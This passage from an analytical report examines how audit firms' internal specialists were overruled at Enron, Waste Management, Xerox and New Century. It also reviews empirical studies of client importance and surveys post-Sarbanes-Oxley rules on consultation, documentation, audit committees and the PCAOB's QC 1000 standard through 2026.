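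6. Dissent never reached the audit committee. In May 2000 Enron's Finance Committee considered the first Raptor with a list of risks in front of it. The first was "accounting scrutiny", and the list offered the reassurance that Causey and Andersen had reviewed the transaction. Powers and Troubh thought this should have prompted the directors to send the proposal to the audit committee, which could then have questioned Andersen closely. The directors instead took Andersen's review as a reason to approve the deal. Nobody told them that Stewart had doubted the design three months earlier.

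## Was Enron an exception? Similar cases and studies of important clients

Enron was not the first client whose accounts Andersen approved while its own staff thought they were wrong. On 19 June 2001, four months after the partners met to decide whether to keep Enron, the firm settled charges over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. KPMG, another of the five largest firms, later came under attack over Xerox, the copier maker, and New Century, a mortgage lender. Andersen's audit team for Waste Management, KPMG's engagement partner for Xerox and a KPMG specialist on New Century each saw a problem before the audit opinion went out.

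### Waste Management: the partners above the team said yes

Andersen had audited Waste Management since before it became a public company in 1971, and called it a "crown jewel" client. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company was a former Andersen auditor. These details come from *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), the SEC order that settled its case against the firm. Andersen neither admitted nor denied the findings.

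Waste Management raised its profits mainly by pushing expenses into later years. For example, it repeatedly cut the depreciation on its trucks and containers, the part of their cost that counts as an expense each year. Andersen's staff had noticed some of this by 1988.

Robert Allgyer became Andersen's engagement partner for Waste Management in 1991. He was also marketing director for Andersen's Chicago office and coordinated the sale of other services to audit clients. Soon after he took over, Waste Management froze the audit fee but let Andersen earn more from "special work". From 1991 to 1997, Waste Management's headquarters paid Andersen $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and paid about $6 million to a consulting firm related to Andersen.

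Andersen's manual required the engagement partner to consult partners with firm-wide duties if the errors a client refused to correct came to more than 8% of its net income from continuing operations. Allgyer did so on the audits for 1993 and 1994. He and Edward Maier, the concurring partner, went to Robert Kutsenda, the regional practice director, and to the head of the Chicago audit division. Allgyer then went to the firm's managing partner, who could stop any Andersen opinion and was also the advisory partner for Waste Management.

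| Audit for | Errors the company would not correct | Whom the team consulted above the concurring partner | Andersen's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $128 million (12% of net income before special items) | Practice director, audit division head, managing partner | Unqualified |
| 1994 | $163 million (11.7% of pre-tax income before special items) | Practice director, audit division head, managing partner | Unqualified |
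| 1995 | $67 million, after the company had offset $160 million against a one-time gain | Practice director (on the offset), managing partner | Unqualified |
| 1996 | $105 million (7.2% of pre-tax income before special charges) | Nobody | Unqualified |

For 1993 and 1994 the partners called the errors immaterial by counting only those that had arisen in the current year. Suppose a company with a profit of $500 million has overstated it by $30 million a year for four years and corrected nothing. The latest error is 6% of profit, which an auditor might let pass, but the accumulated error is $120 million, or 24%. The accumulated figure was the preferred measure in Andersen's manual, and the partners subtracted what they had let pass the year before even though the manual described this as "ordinarily not acceptable".

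In return, they got Waste Management's chief executive to agree to a list of "must do" steps, which the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer and Allgyer signed. The company would write off the old errors, typically over five to seven years, and change some of its methods. This committed Andersen to approving accounts that it knew to be wrong in the meantime, and it gave the company little reason to hurry, though a gradual correction can look like a sensible compromise when the errors are old and the client is finally willing to act. In January 1995 the partners were asking one another whether Waste Management had "taken the pill" yet.

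By the end of 1995 Waste Management had made a $160 million gain from exchanging its stake in a subsidiary, and used it to absorb $160 million of old errors and unrelated expenses without telling investors. Allgyer asked Kutsenda whether Andersen could still give a clean opinion. According to the SEC's *Robert G. Kutsenda, CPA* (2001), Kutsenda recognised that the offset broke GAAP but judged it immaterial, although the errors came to 10% of pre-tax income. He insisted that the company record the gain and the charges separately in its internal ledger and combine them only in the published accounts, so its own books would be more accurate than what its shareholders saw.

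The offset also brought the remaining errors below the 8% trigger. Without it, the team calculated, the errors would have been 13.9% of pre-tax income. In 1996 the errors stood at 7.2%, so Allgyer consulted nobody senior. That figure left out $85.1 million of one-time gains that the company had misclassified, worth another 5.9%, which would have brought the total to about 13%. A numerical trigger is easy to enforce, but Waste Management got under this one through the accounting that the trigger should have brought to senior partners' attention. *Dean L. Buntrock, Phillip B. Rooney, James E. Koenig, Thomas C. Hau*, the SEC's separate case against the company's managers, puts the total eliminated through such offsets at about $490 million.

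Andersen's central specialists did not object either. Audit teams could consult the firm's Accounting Principles Group on difficult questions, much as the Enron team later consulted the PSG. The group's expert on the waste industry agreed that Waste Management could change how it accounted for interest on landfills without disclosing the change. In 1998 he accepted that the company should have recorded a $132 million adjustment at the start of 1995. Giving the specialists a veto would not have helped here, because the specialist agreed with the client.

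The directors heard more than Enron's did. In March 1995 Allgyer and the managing partner met the audit committee privately, told it how large the uncorrected errors were and complained that management had not kept to the plan. Two years later Allgyer gave the committee a paper that described some gains as "improperly recorded". One member of the committee was a former Andersen manager who had been the company's chief financial officer until 1990. Directors have an obvious reason not to act on a complaint when they also hear that the audit opinion will be clean.

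In February 1998, after a change of management, Waste Management corrected its accounts. It had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, and its reported 1996 profit of $192 million became a loss of $39 million. Andersen, which had audited the original accounts and also audited the corrected ones, paid the SEC $7 million to settle. CNNfn's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reported that this was the largest civil penalty ever imposed on one of the five biggest accounting firms. Accountancy Age's *Andersen makes $7m payout to SEC* reported that Allgyer, Maier, a third partner on the audit and Kutsenda agreed to be barred from practice, and could apply for reinstatement after one to five years. Kutsenda was still a partner at Andersen when he settled.

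Andersen's structure gave the staff who doubted Enron's accounting no power to reject it. On the Waste Management audit, the firm's rules required the question to go to people who could have refused, including the head of the firm, but they approved the accounts year after year.

### Xerox: the client has the engagement partner replaced

Xerox leased most of its copiers for a single monthly payment that covered the machine, the financing, service and supplies. Under GAAP it could count the value of the machine as revenue on delivery but had to spread the rest over the life of the lease. From 1997 Xerox's head office recalculated the split near the end of reporting periods and consistently assigned more of the revenue to the machine. The SEC (2003) described the scheme in its complaint against KPMG and four partners.

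One method was to assume that customers were paying very little interest. Suppose a customer pays $10,000 a year for five years for a machine and its financing. At an interest rate of 20%, those payments are worth about $29,900 today, and Xerox could book that much as a sale. At 6%, they are worth about $42,100, which increases the recorded sale by roughly 40%. In Brazil, Xerox assumed 6% or less from early 1998, when banks there were charging one another more than 20%.

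KPMG's Canadian firm called Xerox's interest model "not supportable". The British firm described another Xerox method, which applied American profit margins to European leases, as "playing follow my leader". KPMG's auditors in Tokyo and in Rochester, New York, also objected. The SEC alleged that the partners who ran the audit from Connecticut accepted Xerox's explanations without testing them.

Ronald Safran led KPMG's audits of Xerox for 1998 and 1999. He questioned Xerox's managers more than his predecessors had, and he called a plan to extend one of the accounting methods to Brazil and Mexico "half-baked revenue recognition". In the autumn of 1999 he took his worries about fraudulent reporting to Michael Conway, who headed KPMG's Department of Professional Practice and was the firm's leading expert on professional standards. Safran later told Conway and Joseph Boyle, the partner who dealt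 with Xerox's board, that KPMG had a "professional obligation" to inform the audit committee. None of the three raised the matter at the committee's next meeting, and Safran signed the opinion for 1999.

By then Xerox had asked for Safran's removal. In the summer or early autumn its chief executive and chief financial officer complained about him to KPMG's chairman, Stephen Butler. KPMG normally reviewed an engagement partner's assignment after five years, and Safran had held the post for less than two. Butler offered him a job in Finland, which he declined. KPMG replaced him anyway after he finished the 1999 audit. It was the second time in six years that the firm had removed a lead partner early at Xerox's request.

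Carl Bass was an adviser to the Enron team when Andersen took him off the account, whereas Safran had the authority to refuse Xerox an audit opinion. Safran never used that authority, but his questions alone irritated Xerox enough that it wanted a different partner.

KPMG chose Conway, its most senior technical partner, to succeed him, which could be defended as a way to be strict with a difficult client. But after the British office warned Conway that Xerox's methods did not reflect "commercial reality", he approved the 2000 accounts with only a limited correction. He testified in 2001 that he did not understand the phrase and suggested that it was a British term. Conway had both the technical expertise and the power to decide, which had belonged to different people at Enron, yet Xerox still got most of what it wanted.

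The concurring reviewer, Thomas Yoho, did no better. He learned that work papers were missing and that KPMG's auditors in Brazil disagreed with those running the audit. The SEC (2006) found that he did not pursue these problems and wrote a brief report that mentioned none of them. Anyone who relied on his report would have thought the review had gone smoothly, just as anyone who relied on the Houston memos would have thought Bass had no objections to the Raptors.

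KPMG disputed much of this. In a statement printed in Accountancy Age's *IN FULL*, the firm stood by its audits and pointed out that Xerox's next auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had shared its conclusions until Xerox settled with the SEC in April 2002. That agreement is fair evidence that the rules left some room for judgement. It is weaker as a defence of the increases in leased machines' estimated future value, because GAAP prohibited them outright and, according to the SEC, KPMG's own staff had said so.

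KPMG settled in 2005 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, including that the partner was replaced after Xerox complained. In the civil case it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $9.8 million of audit fees, plus about $2.7 million in interest, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2005). The following year Safran and Conway each agreed to pay $150,000. Safran could apply to practise before the SEC again after three years, Conway after two, and Anthony Dolanski, who had led the 1997 audit, after one.

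So the partner who had raised the most doubts received the longest suspension. He had signed two of the opinions, and his warnings were good evidence that he knew what he was signing. The regulator creates an unfortunate incentive here, because an engagement partner who writes down his doubts and then gives way may end up worse off than one who never looked closely.

### New Century: "The client thinks we are done"

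New Century lent money to home buyers with poor credit. In February 2007 it admitted that its accounts were wrong, and less than two months later it filed for bankruptcy. Michael Missal, the bankruptcy examiner, investigated the accounting. His 581-page report became public on 26 March 2008, according to The D&O Diary's *New Century Examiner's Report Faults KPMG, Company Officials* (2008).

The dispute inside KPMG concerned New Century's 2005 accounts. In a later lawsuit, reported by Courthouse News, the bankruptcy trustee named the two men and quoted an email. John Klinge, a KPMG specialist, was still questioning one of New Century's accounting practices on the eve of the deadline for its annual report. John Donovan, the engagement partner, replied, "I am very disappointed we are still discussing this." He said that he considered the matter finished, that the client did too, and that going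 on would only "piss everybody off".

Donovan prevailed, and the trustee alleged that KPMG then issued its opinion before completing the audit so that New Century could file on time. In the quoted part of the email, Donovan objected to prolonging the discussion and did not address whether Klinge was right. David Duncan had at least argued with the PSG about the accounting. A client can therefore weaken a review merely by leaving little time for it. Safran had complained of this at Xerox, where he thought managers deliberately announced changes late.

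Missal told a reporter that he had seen emails in which the engagement partner worried that New Century might replace KPMG. He thought KPMG had "acquiesced overly to the client" and found this hard to believe so soon after Enron, according to Calculated Risk's *New Century's Improper Accounting* (2008). Missal concluded in his report that KPMG had "failed to demonstrate appropriate professional skepticism" about management's judgements and could face a negligence suit, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG Blamed in New Century Collapse*. KPMG denied that its oversight had been lax, Kahn (2008) reported for National Public Radio.

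Missal did not conclude that New Century had manipulated its earnings on purpose, although its errors almost always increased them. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Xerox that auditors knowingly let a client mislead investors. But it shows that even after Congress rewrote the rules for auditors in response to Enron, an engagement partner could still dismiss a specialist's objections at the last minute to keep a client happy.

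### Why the public rarely sees an auditor win

The Xerox case also includes the closest example of a client giving way to its auditor. In early 1999 Safran told Xerox that it was wrong to book the income from price increases and lease extensions immediately. Xerox at first only reduced the amounts, but by the end of the year it had reversed everything that KPMG had counted as improper for 1999. Some of its Latin American units resumed the practice in 2000.

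KPMG held firmer with Xerox in 2001. Xerox delayed its annual report while KPMG examined the company's accounting and its business in Mexico, according to PrintWeek's *Xerox to part with long term auditor*. But the SEC was already investigating and had begun questioning KPMG's staff under oath, so giving way had become much riskier for the firm. KPMG later argued that it had forced Xerox to correct its results, and called possible SEC charges "a great injustice", the Los Angeles Times' *KPMG May Face SEC Charges Over Xerox Audits* reported. The correction KPMG obtained was $276 million of pre-tax earnings. Xerox changed auditors in 2001, and the correction under KPMG's successor was $1.9 billion.

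Neither episode is a clear example of central specialists making a client back down. There are probably many such cases, but outsiders almost never learn of them. If a specialist persuades a client to record a loss, the published accounts show the loss but not the argument. Auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, and a company does not want to reveal what it tried to report. In the United States, a listed company must disclose recent disagreements with its auditor if it changes auditors, but not if it keeps the same one.

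Publicly known cases can be a very unrepresentative sample of these disputes. Suppose that specialists dispute 1,000 accounting treatments in a year and win 950 times. Of the 50 disputes they lose, perhaps ten lead to a collapse or an investigation. The public would then see only ten disputes, all of which the client won, even though the specialists won 95% of the time. We therefore can't estimate how often internal review fails from Enron, Waste Management, Xerox and New Century, though these cases do show how it fails.

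### Fees against reputation

Economists usually describe an auditor as facing two opposing incentives. The first is fee dependence, since an auditor who offends a large client may lose its fees. The second is reputation. Investors pay attention to an audit opinion only if they trust the firm, so a firm caught approving false accounts may lose clients, face lawsuits and find that its opinions are worth less. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the classic version of the reputation argument, Linda DeAngelo reasoned that a firm with many clients has more to lose from being caught cheating for any one of them, and so has less reason to cheat.

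For the firm as a whole, being strict makes more financial sense than giving way. Enron brought in 0.6% of Andersen's revenue in 2000. If exposure would destroy the firm, the expected loss from giving way to keep a client of that size exceeds the expected gain once the chance of ruin is above about 0.6%, or one in 170. Few partners would knowingly accept a higher risk than that to their own partnership.

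If a client leaves, the engagement partner loses much of his own work at once, while the damage from a scandal falls on every partner and may come years later. Andersen took its billings to Waste Management into account when it set Allgyer's pay, and its compensation committee's notes mention the "millions" of dollars of work that had followed since he took over. But his largest rise came in 1996, partly because another company had tried to recruit him and partly because he had won new work from a public agency in Chicago.

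Being caught also cost the firms less than the theory assumes. Andersen's $7 million penalty over Waste Management was about 28% of the $25 million that it and the consulting firm had billed the company's headquarters from 1991 to 1997. KPMG paid roughly $22.5 million over Xerox, about 27% of the $82 million it had earned from the company in four years. A partner who counted only the payments to the regulator would have concluded that the firm had still profited, though shareholder lawsuits could add much more to the cost.

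Enron kept Andersen as its auditor for seven months after the Waste Management settlement. Clients abandoned Andersen in 2002, after its criminal indictment over shredded documents. The loss of its reputation then destroyed the firm, but earlier sanctions for bad audits had not set off a similar loss of clients.

In a doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Organizational Forms and Client Relationships on Professional Behaviour*, Rajshree Prakash (2008) asked why elite firms would endanger their reputation, "arguably their core asset", for Enron. She studied transcripts of the congressional hearings and found that the professionals defended themselves by citing the accepted rules of their profession and barely acknowledged any duty to the public. This suggests that the firms may have cared a great deal about their reputation, but among people other than the public. Andersen picked Allgyer for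 Waste Management partly for his "devotion to client service", and the people who hire auditors may value a reputation for that more than one for strictness.

### What the studies of important clients found

Researchers have tried to measure which incentive is stronger by comparing large numbers of audits. In *Does Size Matter?* (2001), J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis reasoned that a client might matter little to a national firm but a great deal to one of its offices. They therefore measured each client's size relative to the office's other clients, using sales because American companies did not yet have to publish their audit fees.

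Reynolds and Francis then looked at two signs of leniency. The first was whether the auditor issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that a struggling company might not survive the next year. The second was the size of the company's accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash received, after subtracting what its business would normally produce. Unusually high accruals can mean that managers are overstating profit and the auditor is letting them.

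Reynolds and Francis found no evidence that the largest firms favoured their offices' bigger clients. If anything, the auditors were stricter with them, which Reynolds and Francis took as a sign that protecting the firm's reputation mattered more than keeping the fee. A large client's failure attracts lawsuits and press coverage, so an office has good reason to audit that client carefully.

Gopal Krishnan's *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News in a Timely Fashion?* (2005) compares clients of the office that audited Enron with Houston companies audited by other large firms. A fall in a company's share price usually means that investors have learned something bad, and a cautious auditor will make the company reflect that news in its profits soon afterwards. Krishnan found that the profits of Andersen's Houston clients reflected bad news less promptly.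 This is the best statistical evidence that the Houston office's problems went beyond the Enron audit, though companies that wanted a lenient auditor may have sought out Andersen.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey examined restatements by about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001 to see whether Andersen as a whole was worse than its rivals. After controlling for clients' size, industry and region and for the year, they found no significant difference in restatements between Andersen's clients and those of the other big firms.

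The two results on Andersen are compatible, because one office can be lax within an otherwise ordinary firm. Comparing restatements would also be unlikely to reveal a modest difference between firms. If 5% of companies restate, a firm with 200 clients should expect about ten restatements, but chance would often produce anything from seven to thirteen. Andersen's clients could have been a fifth more likely to restate than its rivals' clients without the difference being clear in the figures.

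Later studies suggest that how auditors weigh fees against reputation depends on how likely they are to be punished. *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Chan Li, 2009) found no link in 2001 between a client's importance to an office and the auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion. In 2003, after Andersen's collapse, auditors were more willing to issue one to important clients. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Shimin Chen, Sunny Sun and Donghui Wu, 2010) examined individual auditors, who sign opinions by name in China. From 1995 to 2000, they were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients who mattered more to them personally. This pattern did not persist from 2001 to 2004, when investors had gained stronger legal protection.

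The Chinese result is relevant to Enron because it concerns individual auditors. Reynolds and Francis measured how important a client was to an office, but Enron dominated one partner's career, and an office-level average can obscure the effect on a partner in that position.

Anna Gold, Robert Knechel and Philip Wallage tested one remedy in *The Effect of the Strictness of Consultation Requirements on Fraud Consultation* (2012). They gave experienced Dutch auditors a case with a possible fraud and varied whether the rules required or only recommended consulting an expert. The auditors were more inclined to consult under the stricter rule, so mandatory consultation probably gets more questions to the specialists. This kind of experiment does not settle whether auditors then follow the advice.

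### What the figures leave out

The large comparisons are all based on published accounts and signed opinions. A clean opinion looks the same in the data whether every specialist agreed with it or the engagement partner overruled them all. Andersen's opinion on Enron for 2000 and its opinion on an honest company are both recorded as "unqualified".

Restatements have a further weakness, because a company restates only after somebody finds the error and insists on a correction. Xerox's figure rose almost sevenfold when a new auditor checked the same years. Enron would have counted as a restating client in November 2001, but the profits it took back came mainly from Chewco and the Rhythms hedge. For the Raptors, which Andersen's specialists had objected to most strongly, Enron corrected only shareholders' equity and did not restate the profits that the hedges had protected. An audit firm that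 always overruled its specialists could therefore have few restatements if nobody rechecked its clients' accounts.

The statistics also leave out disputes that never start. If Bass's removal made his colleagues more cautious about objecting, the number of recorded disagreements would fall, and the firm would seem to have improved by that measure.

To determine how often specialists are overruled, researchers would need the firms' consultation files, showing what the audit team asked, what answer it got, what the client reported and whether the specialist still worked on the account a year later. Audit firms keep those files confidential, and courts and regulators usually open them only after something has gone wrong.

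## 2002 to 2026: what the reforms changed inside audit firms

Since 2002 an outside regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has been able to read audit firms' consultation files without waiting for a collapse. Congress created this nonprofit through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, enacted on 30 July of that year. Under the SEC's supervision, the PCAOB writes the auditing standards for listed companies and inspects the firms. Until then the profession had largely regulated itself, with the large firms reviewing one another. Deloitte had finished such a review of Andersen by the start of 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, and had passed the firm.

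### The specialists' advice still does not bind the audit team

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the PCAOB to write standards on "consultation within such firm on accounting and auditing questions". None of the standards the PCAOB has written since gives the person consulted a veto. An engagement partner may settle a disagreement with a specialist in his own favour, but he must explain in the audit file how he settled it.

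The engagement quality reviewer, formerly called the concurring partner, has the closest thing to a veto. Under Auditing Standard (AS) 1220, the firm may let the client use its opinion "only after the engagement quality reviewer provides concurring approval". Michael Lowther already had that power over the Enron audit. In 2009 the PCAOB added steps the reviewer must take before approving. The reviewer must evaluate whether the team has held appropriate consultations on difficult or contentious matters, and must read the records of them, including the conclusions. The reviewer may not have led the audit in either of the two previous years.

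AS 1220 covers quarterly reviews as well as audits. Had it applied in the spring of 2001, Lowther would have had to read what John Stewart and Carl Bass thought of pooling the Raptors before he approved the quarter's figures. He could still have sided with David Duncan. He could also have kept running Andersen's energy practice in Houston, because the standard requires a reviewer to be objective but does not bar one from the same office as the audit team.

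The international standards, which most countries outside the United States use in some form, go a little further. Under ISQM 1, the international standard on firms' quality management, a firm must aim to ensure that teams consult on contentious matters and that "the conclusions agreed are implemented". Under a companion standard, ISA 220, the engagement partner may not date the audit report until the firm has resolved any difference of opinion. That would have made it harder for a partner to dismiss a specialist's objections just before a filing deadline, as happened at New Century. But if the partner and the specialist never agree, each firm's own procedure determines who makes the final decision.

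No regulator requires a firm to make its central specialists' answer final, but a firm can write that rule into its manual. Inspectors could then fault it for letting a partner ignore the manual.

### The file has to include the dissent

Andersen told its partners to keep what supported their conclusions. An SEC rule now requires auditors to keep important records, including records of consultations, for seven years, even if these are "inconsistent with the auditor's final conclusions". The PCAOB's AS 1215 requires the audit team to document "disagreements among members of the engagement team or with others consulted" and the basis for resolving them. Once the team has closed the file, shortly after issuing its opinion, it may add papers but not remove any, and it must record who made each addition, when and why.

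Congress also made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one the person only expects, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

These rules would have made the Houston memos on the Raptors a clear breach of professional standards, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. But the engagement team still writes the account of what the specialist thought. AS 1215 directs dissenting members of the team to record their own disagreement, but Bass was not on the team. ISA 220 handles this better because the partner must determine that the conclusions of a consultation "are agreed with the party consulted", so Bass would have had to see the memo.

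Some partners may respond to the documentation rules by phoning a specialist for an informal view before deciding whether to consult officially. If they dislike the answer, they can drop the question or reword it. An inspector who reads the file cannot easily find out about the call.

### A client that wants another reviewer

When Richard Causey asked Andersen to stop consulting Bass, no specific rule prohibited the request. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now makes it unlawful for a company's officers or directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC implemented this as Rule 13b2-2. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the SEC release explaining the rule, gives one example of conduct that could violate it as trying to have a partner removed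 from an audit for objecting to the company's accounting.

Causey's request fits this closely. Bass was an adviser and not a partner on the audit, but that probably would not have protected Causey, because the SEC described its list as incomplete. The rule also covers failed attempts. It does not require that the officer intended fraud, only that he should have known the accounts could end up materially misleading if he succeeded.

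The rule also covers some of the other pressure that auditors faced at Enron and Xerox. The SEC said that people acting under an officer's direction might include outsiders who sign side agreements that help a company mislead its auditor, and even partners in the audit firm who pressure a colleague. It also accepted that creating undue time pressure could be improper influence in some circumstances.

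Still, a careful client can get round section 303. The SEC acknowledged that there may be "many legitimate reasons to replace individuals" on an audit, and it said it did not intend to punish people for debating accounting. Enron's complaint was that Bass was too cynical. An officer who complains today only about a specialist's manner has given a permitted kind of reason, and the SEC would have to prove that it was a pretext. If he complains in person, there may be no document to prove it with. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under section 303, so shareholders cannot sue.

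Rule 13b2-2 also restrains the company, but Andersen made the decision to remove Bass. No PCAOB standard expressly forbids an audit firm to replace a specialist at a client's request, or expressly requires it to tell the audit committee about the request. No rule prevents the client from learning the specialist's name. Andersen's staff were so at home in Enron's offices partly because the firm had taken over Enron's internal audit. The Act now bars auditors from doing that, but external auditors still spend much of their time at the client's premises and talk to its accountants every day.

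A specialist in Bass's position may have some protection under employment law. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the Act's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers covers employees of a listed company's contractors as well as its own staff. But he would have to be an employee, which a partner may not be. He would also have to reasonably believe that he was reporting fraud or a breach of securities rules, and show that losing one client was a punishment.

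### Fees, rotation and the decision to keep a client

Congress set out to reduce auditors' financial interest in their clients. Section 201 bars a firm from selling certain services to an audit client, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial systems and internal audit. Section 202 requires the client's audit committee to approve nearly all other services in advance. The SEC also barred audit partners from being paid for selling non-audit services to their own audit clients. Andersen had based part of Robert Allgyer's pay on such sales to Waste Management.

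The reforms would have eliminated only part of the $27 million in "other" fees that Enron paid Andersen. Andersen would have lost the internal audit work. But the list of banned services does not include advice on how to account for a special purpose entity, and such advice brought in much of the money. Enron's audit committee would have had to approve it, and given how the committee behaved, it probably would have.

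Firms have also avoided the approval requirement. JD Supra describes an SEC case in which an audit firm labelled work on clients' financial software as auditing, so the clients' audit committees never got to consider whether the work compromised the firm's independence.

Section 203 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave an audit after five years. Duncan took over Enron in 1997, and the 2001 audit would have been his fifth, so the rule would have allowed him to sign every Enron opinion he signed. The Act does not limit how long a company can keep the same audit firm, whereas European Union rules generally require a change after ten years. Andersen had been Enron's auditor since 1985.

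Section 206 requires an auditor to wait one year before taking a top finance job at a client. This would have made just as little difference to Causey, who had left Andersen for Enron about ten years before he complained about Bass.

EU rules also require an audit firm to discuss its independence with a client's audit committee if that client has provided more than 15% of the firm's total fees for three years running. Enron provided 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Such a test is aimed at small firms with one big client and does not detect a partner with one big client inside a big firm.

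No US rule stops the people who earn money from a client from deciding whether to keep it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires quality control standards to cover "the acceptance and continuation of engagements", and under ISQM 1 firms must not let financial priorities lead them to inappropriate judgements about which clients to keep. But each firm chooses who takes part in the decision.

Section 301 makes the audit committee, not management, "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the auditor, but management has kept some influence. The SEC (2021) charged Ernst & Young (EY) and three current or former partners over misconduct while the firm was pursuing the audit of a company with nearly $5 billion in revenue. It also charged the company's then chief accounting officer, who held the same post as Causey had at Enron. They settled for a total of more than $10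 million.

### What the audit committee hears

Section 301 also bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company. That would have disqualified Lord Wakeham, whom Enron was paying as a consultant.

The audit committee's duties include resolving "disagreements between management and the auditor regarding financial reporting". At Enron, there was usually no such disagreement by the time the accounts were ready, because Duncan had accepted Enron's view. The disagreement was between Duncan and his own firm's specialists. Section 204 has a similar gap. The auditor must tell the committee which alternative treatments it has discussed with management and which one the firm prefers, but in practice the engagement partner speaks for the firm, so the committee may not hear the specialists' objections.

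AS 1301, which the PCAOB adopted in 2012, is the rule that bears most directly on what Enron's directors never heard. Under it, the auditor should tell the audit committee about matters that are "difficult or contentious" and "for which the auditor consulted outside the engagement team". The pooling of the Raptors was plainly contentious, and Duncan had consulted on it.

However, the auditor has to report only matters that it "reasonably determined" to be relevant to the committee's oversight, and the engagement team makes that judgement. The standard also does not expressly require the team to report what the specialist advised. A partner could tell the directors that accounting for the Raptors had been complex and that he had consulted the national office, and leave them thinking the office had agreed. A similar statement about the first Raptor falsely reassured Enron's Finance Committee.

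Since 2019 auditors of the largest listed companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters" in their published opinions. These are matters they discussed with the audit committee that required especially difficult judgement, and auditors choose them partly by considering what consultations they held outside the team. Investors can therefore sometimes tell which questions were hard, but not whether anyone in the firm disagreed with the answer.

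### QC 1000 and the outside reviewer

Most of these rules apply to individual audits, but QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, applies to the entire firm. It replaces standards that the profession wrote before the PCAOB existed. A firm must set objectives for the quality of its audits, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, design responses, monitor whether the responses work, and fix those that don't. Every year it must evaluate the whole system and report the result to the PCAOB, and a named person must certify the report.

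The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. The approved version required any firm that audits more than 100 listed companies to have an External QC Function, made up of one or more people from outside the firm with no tie that could interfere with their judgement. According to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), these outsiders had to evaluate the significant judgements the firm made when it assessed its own quality control. So an outsider in this role at Andersen would not have ruled on the Raptors, but might have asked why the firm thought its consultation system was working.

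The standard was due to take effect in December 2025, but in August 2025 the PCAOB postponed it for a year. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, feared that the delay might be a tactic to hold the standard back until a newly appointed board could withdraw it. On 9 September 2026 the new board kept QC 1000 but dropped several of its requirements, including the outside reviewer. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on 15 December.

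The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board dropped the reviewer because the audit firm would choose, pay and evaluate that person and could remove him, so he might protect his relationship with the firm rather than challenge it. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis thought a true safeguard would need independent control over the reviewer's appointment and pay, which would be hard to arrange in a private firm.

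Critics have long made the same objection to auditors. In 2002 Congress responded by giving independent directors the choice of auditor, rather than by abolishing audits. Private audit firms often have no comparable body, but the PCAOB could have tried to require one. Logothetis's argument is at least as good a reason to strengthen the role as to scrap it.

George Botic, a board member, voted for the package but was disappointed by this part of it. The PCAOB had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms that each audit more than 500 listed companies. It calculated that these firms' clients make up about 98% of the US stock market by value. Ho reports that Botic doubted cost was a serious obstacle for such firms. The PCAOB's investor advisers also wanted to keep some independent challenge, and pointed out that private equity funds have been buying into accounting firms. Logothetis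 replied that investors and audit committees can still ask for an independent review if they think it is worth paying for.

### The case that the rules cost too much

Audit firms generally accept the aims of QC 1000 but object to its details. In letters to the PCAOB, several complained that its prescriptive requirements added cost and complexity without improving audits enough to justify them. Some firms had trouble finding qualified people for the outside role. A Texas accountants' society warned that a firm with nearly 100 listed clients might stop taking on more to stay below the threshold. That would be a loss, because the four largest firms already audit most of the market and an audit committee that wants to change auditors has few alternatives. Others thought foreign firms might give up their PCAOB registration.

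SEC commissioner Hester Peirce made a more sympathetic version of this criticism in *SEC as EQCF* (2024). She agreed that "troublingly high" rates of deficient audits suggested an overhaul was warranted, but thought the PCAOB needed more time to get the standard right.

The heaviest costs of the 2002 reforms have come mainly from section 404 of the Act, under which auditors must also examine a company's internal controls. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from that audit in 2010. Recording a specialist's disagreement, or mentioning it to the audit committee, costs little by comparison, so the complaints about QC 1000 are a weak argument against strengthening the rules on dissent.

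### What inspections measure

Every year the PCAOB inspects a selection of audits by the largest firms. The usual measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of those audits in which inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives the results of the 2025 inspections, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

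| Firm | Part I.A deficiency rate, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| EY | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Smaller firms do worse. In 2024 the rate was 39% for all inspected firms and 52% for a group of eight mid-sized ones, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

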